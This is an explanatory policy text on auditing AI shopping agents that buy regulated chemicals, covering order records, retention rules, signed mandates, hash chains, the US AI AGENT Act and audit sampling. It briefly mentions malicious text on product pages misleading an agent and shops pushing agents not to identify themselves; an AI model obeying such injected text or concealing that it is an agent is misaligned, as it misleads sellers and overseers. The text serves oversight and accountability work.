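After any update, the provider should run the same cases on the old and new versions and examine those where the outcome changed. Suppose both versions fail six of 3,000 cases. If they fail the same six, the update probably changed little, but if they fail six different ones, the update fixed six errors and introduced six others without changing the overall failure rate.

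An agent's performance on cases that developers have already used to correct it is poor evidence of how it will handle new ones. Lichkovski and colleagues publish a sample of their test and keep a private set for evaluating future models. An authority or independent laboratory could do the same with a test of regulated purchases.

The private set should include listings that change between two orders. For example, a manufacturer might raise the strength of a wood bleach from 10% to 30% but keep the same name, picture and product code. An agent told to "buy the same again" for the workshop should notice the change and hand the order over if the seller hasn't verified the business.

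## Keeping records and auditing them

If a manufacturer strengthens a wood bleach without renaming it, an inspector who later opens the product page sees only the new strength. The inspector can't tell from the page whether a workshop's agent bought the weaker version or bought the stronger one without the required check. Testing the agent before release can't show what happened in a particular order either, so somebody has to keep a record when the order is placed.

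### What a record has to contain

An outsider should be able to reconstruct the order without relying on the agent's own account of it.

| Part of the record | What to store for the workshop's bleach | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The owner's own words | Agent provider |
| Product data as seen | The page and safety data sheet the agent read, with the time | Agent provider |
| Rule applied | The 12% limit, the country and the date of the list | Agent provider, and the seller for its own check |
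| Proof of entitlement | The result and date of the seller's check | Seller |
| Declarations | The stated use, word for word, and who wrote it | Seller, though only the agent provider may know who wrote it |
| Approvals | What the owner approved, when and how | Agent provider, plus the seller if there is a mandate |
| Model version | The model, its settings and the software around it | Agent provider |
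| Outcome | The order number, payment and delivery | Seller, payment company and courier |

A declaration such as "Lightening oak table tops for customers" looks the same on the seller's form whether the owner or the agent typed it, but responsibility for a false statement depends largely on who did. The agent provider should therefore log the source of every field its agent fills in.

Joining the companies' records is difficult because each company uses its own reference. The agent provider numbers the conversation, the seller numbers the order, and the payment company may see a different substitute card number each time. An auditor could match the records by time and amount, unless several customers paid 18.90 euros within the same minute. Data-protection law also limits what the companies may show each other. If the agent runs on the user's computer, the user holds the records the provider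 would otherwise keep, and can delete them.

Google's payment protocol, AP2, includes a hash of the signed checkout in its mandates, which an auditor can use to find the same purchase in different companies' files. On an ordinary website, the agent can instead save the seller's order number with its own record, which takes almost no effort.

### How long to keep it

Under the EU's explosives law, a seller that supplies a restricted precursor to a business must keep the information from its check for 18 months from the transaction and show it to inspectors or police on request. The law sets no retention period for agent providers.

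The 18-month retention period is awkward to apply because a seller can rely on one check for a year. Suppose a seller checked the workshop on 10 March 2026 and relied on that check for an order on 1 March 2027. If it counted 18 months from the first sale, it could delete the file in September 2027. An inspector who asked that winter about the March 2027 order would find no evidence of a check. The seller should count from the last order that relied on the check and keep the file until 1 September 2028, almost 30 months after collecting it.

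EU data-protection law favours keeping less data for less time. The seller can cite its legal duty to keep the information, but an agent provider needs a separate justification.

A reasonable compromise is for the provider to keep only the items in the table for regulated orders, also for 18 months, and to delete the surrounding conversation on its normal schedule. It doesn't need a copy of anyone's passport or licence, because a note that the seller confirmed the business on a given date is enough. It should also keep these audit records apart from any purchase history it uses to detect suspicious orders, so that records kept to check the agent aren't used to monitor the customer.

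A provider could reduce the data further by storing hashes in place of some documents. If the user or seller later produces the original, the auditor can confirm that nobody has changed it, but the hash is no use to the auditor if everybody has deleted the original. A hash of a short answer also offers little privacy, since anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this.

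### What signed mandates add

An auditor can use a signed mandate to confirm that the user approved the basket and its price, without relying on the agent provider's word. This would settle most disputes over whether the workshop agreed to buy a 25-litre drum.

A mandate leaves most of the other rows in the table empty. It doesn't contain the seller's check on the business, the legal limit the agent applied or the safety data sheet it read. Sfiris (2026), in *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce*, lists other things AP2 leaves to the seller, including whether stock and policy information is current and whether the seller should accept the order. Malicious text on a product page can also mislead an agent before anyone signs anything, so a valid signature isn't evidence that the agent had good information.

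Signatures don't reveal missing records either. A provider could delete an embarrassing order and leave the other 49,999 records with valid signatures. One remedy is to include in each new record a hash of the previous one. If someone removes record 57, the hash in record 58 won't match record 56, which now comes before it. The provider could still hide the deletion by rebuilding the chain from that point, so it should send the latest hash to an outside body every day. The auditor can then check the chain against the hashes that body holds.

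### Evidence from the seller's side

In a dispute, the agent's record of a product page is only one party's account. The October 2026 benchmark *Get In, Decide, Prove* examines what other evidence would be available. It checks whether an agent can reach a shop's offer, whether the published terms are enough to determine if the offer meets the buyer's instructions, and what could later prove those terms. It grades each piece of evidence by the claim that evidence can support.

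| Evidence | What it can prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own record | That the agent reported seeing the terms | Whether the shop displayed them |
| An offer the seller signed | That the seller committed to the terms | Whether they are true |
| A copy made by an independent witness | That the shop displayed the terms at a certain time | Whether they are true |
| The payment company's record | The amount, seller, time and payment status | What the user bought |
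| A courier's scan | A delivery and its time | What was in the parcel |

The researchers fully assessed four large companies: an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service that ships hardware. None published enough information for an agent to confirm that its offer met the buyer's instructions, although the resort's cancellation rule was clear enough for an agent to reject its offer. At all four, the agent's own record was the only evidence of the terms before purchase. In wider measurements, software that identified itself couldn't read the home page of 105 of 555 sites, and the full price was clear at only 18 of 330 online stores.

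An AI assistant judged the four companies from one visit each, and the assessment stopped before checkout, where a seller might provide signed terms. None of the purchases involved restricted goods. An auditor can still reuse the format for storing observations, which includes the time, country, exact excerpt, a hash of the captured page and the version of the software that read it. Three of the four companies refused self-identifying software at their offer pages but admitted an ordinary browser that an AI assistant operated with a person present. Shops that do this encourage agents not to identify themselves, and the shops' records then won't show which orders came from agents.

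The Sfiris design, published in July 2026, addresses the risk that the facts behind a decision change before the seller acts on it. The seller's system stores each decision with hashes of the facts it used, the result and the decision as a whole. Before acting, the system compares those facts with the current ones. If the price, stock, policy or user's authorisation has changed, it must decide again.

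A version for regulated goods could add the product's strength, the date of the legal list and the status of the buyer's licence. If an authority revoked the licence at noon and the seller's system was notified, the seller's 9 a.m. approval would no longer be enough for a 3 p.m. order.

Sfiris tried the design on eight invented scenarios. In seven, the system allowed an action, then blocked it after something relevant changed until it had made a new decision. In the eighth, it kept a refusal in place although hostile software tried to supply different data on a second reading. Bypassing one safeguard at a time produced the predicted failure in all five trials, so those safeguards had been preventing the failures. But Sfiris designed both the software and the scenarios, none of which concerned a licence, and acknowledges that the results don't establish legal compliance or a complete set of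 rules. An auditor would learn which facts the seller's system relied on, but would still have to check that it applied the right law to them.

The design offers two ways to authenticate a decision, Ed25519 and HMAC. Ed25519 uses a private key to sign a record and a public key to check it, as the signatures of certified agents do, so outsiders can check a record without being able to forge it. HMAC uses the same secret key to create and check an authentication code, so anyone who can check a record could also have forged it. Sellers should therefore use Ed25519 for records that outsiders will audit.

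### The US AI AGENT Act

A US Senate bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, would require some shopping agents to keep records. Senator Mark Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as pending there. It will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, although Warner could introduce it again.

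The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would cover software agents that a user has expressly authorised, in a documented, limited and revocable way, to deal with a large online platform. A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, so a small chemical supplier would fall far below the threshold. People who run an agent for themselves count as its provider. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the introduced bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user, which is how the workshop's agent shops.

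Under the draft, an agent must keep real-time records of what it does for the user and provide them on request, except for any the user has told it to delete. This exception protects privacy and is appropriate for ordinary purchases, but for regulated goods it would let a buyer who lied about a chemical's use erase the evidence. The agent also has to record only its "actions", which may not include the page it read or the rule it applied, and only the user has a right to the records. Legislators could close most of these gaps by requiring a fuller record for regulated orders and suspending the user's right to delete it for a fixed period.

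NIST, the US standards institute, would have 180 days after enactment to identify open protocols, or to publish model standards where none exist. These would include ways to verify an agent's identity and registration, revoke its authority in real time, and create auditable records of its actions. A common record format would be very useful, because much of the difficulty in joining records comes from each company inventing its own format. The draft also lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set special terms for particular commercial settings, for reasons that include personal safety. The FTC could use that power to require proof of entitlement in the record.

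Some of this is a long way off. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* argued that the draft's prerequisites, including privacy and security protections, were not yet in place. In September, Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on a separate House proposal that would have NIST write standards on how organisations verify the actions agents take on their systems. The proposal is mainly about security, but auditors could also draw on the standards.

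### Auditing a sample

Suppose a provider's agents completed 50,000 orders for regulated goods in a year. An auditor draws 400 at random and finds eight whose records contain no proof that the buyer was entitled to the goods. The best estimate is that 2% of all the orders, or 1,000, lack this proof.

A different 400 orders would have given a slightly different figure, so the auditor also needs a range. The usual 95% range contains every true rate *p* that lies close enough to the observed 2%:

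|0.02 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/400)

This holds for rates from about 1.0% to 3.9%, or roughly 500 to 1,950 orders. To halve the width of the range, the auditor has to check about four times as many orders. If 32 of 1,600 checked orders lacked proof, the range would be about 1.4% to 2.8%.

Missing files can matter more than the size of the sample. Suppose the sellers never reply about another 20 of the 400 orders. If all 20 had proof, the share of the sample without proof is still 2%, but if none did, it rises to 28 out of 400, or 7%. After allowing for chance, the true rate in that second case could be nearly 10%, or about 5,000 orders.

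*Get In, Decide, Prove* gives an example of two assessments that both scored 50 out of 100, one based on 90% of the planned evidence and the other on 15%. Depending on the missing evidence, the first score could have been anywhere from 45 to 55, and the second from 7.5 to 92.5. An auditor of regulated orders should likewise publish the lowest and highest possible scores, because a provider could otherwise improve its result by losing files.

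The average may also hide a higher failure rate among the most dangerous goods. If 48,000 of the 50,000 orders were for wine and 2,000 for restricted precursors, a random sample of 400 would contain only about 16 precursor orders. Even if all 16 had proof, the failure rate for precursors could be as high as 17%. The auditor should draw a separate sample of perhaps 300 precursor orders.

If the agent mistook strong bleach for an ordinary cleaning product, that order won't be among the 50,000 on the provider's list of regulated orders. The auditor should therefore take another sample from orders for chemicals and finishing supplies that the agent treated as unregulated, and look up the strength of each product again.

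### Who appoints the auditor

A provider that chooses its own auditor can choose a more lenient one next year. A draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner tries to limit this problem by letting the FTC recognise independent bodies that publish standards and regularly assess agents against them. Their certificates would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance. The FTC couldn't recognise a body that gets most of its revenue from a single agent provider or large platform, or is owned or controlled by one. The rule is useful but easy to satisfy, since a body that earned 45% of its income from each of two providers would still qualify.

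It would be better for a public authority to assign the auditor from an approved list and for the provider to pay a fixed fee. There is also a practical reason for this in the EU, where sellers must show their files on precursor customers to inspectors and police but don't have to show them to an auditor hired by an agent provider. Without the authority's help, a private auditor might see only the provider's records of each order.

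The number of regulated orders an agent completes by itself is a better trigger for an outside audit than its authority to execute transactions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) puts any agent with full authority to execute transactions in the highest risk tier, however low the agent's other scores, and suggests third-party validation as one of the controls for that tier. Read literally, that would cover an agent that buys only desk lamps. An agent that hands over all regulated orders may need only an occasional check that it does so.

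### After a bad result

If eight orders lack proof of a buyer check, some of them may still have been lawful sales. One seller may have checked the buyer and lost the file, which breaks the retention rule but probably put nobody in danger. Another may have relied on a check from fourteen months earlier, and a third may have checked nothing. The auditor should establish what happened in each case before anyone discusses penalties.

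The auditor should then look for a common cause. If six of the eight orders came from one shop, or followed the same model update, the auditor should examine every regulated order from that shop or version, not just those in the sample. In the meantime, the provider should have its agent hand over purchases of the affected kind. The sellers should carry out the missing checks, even though the goods have already gone, and report any order that now looks suspicious.

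The authority should decide in advance which results will trigger a restriction or a fine, so that it can't relax the standard for a popular service. It should also penalise a missing file at least as heavily as a file that reveals a mistake, because otherwise a provider could reduce its penalties by keeping worse records.

Before lifting a restriction, the authority should have the auditor sample orders placed after the repair. If all 400 sampled orders had proof, the failure rate would probably be below 0.75%. Up to 375 of the next 50,000 orders could still lack proof, so for precursors the authority might reasonably ask for a larger sample before letting the agent complete orders alone again.
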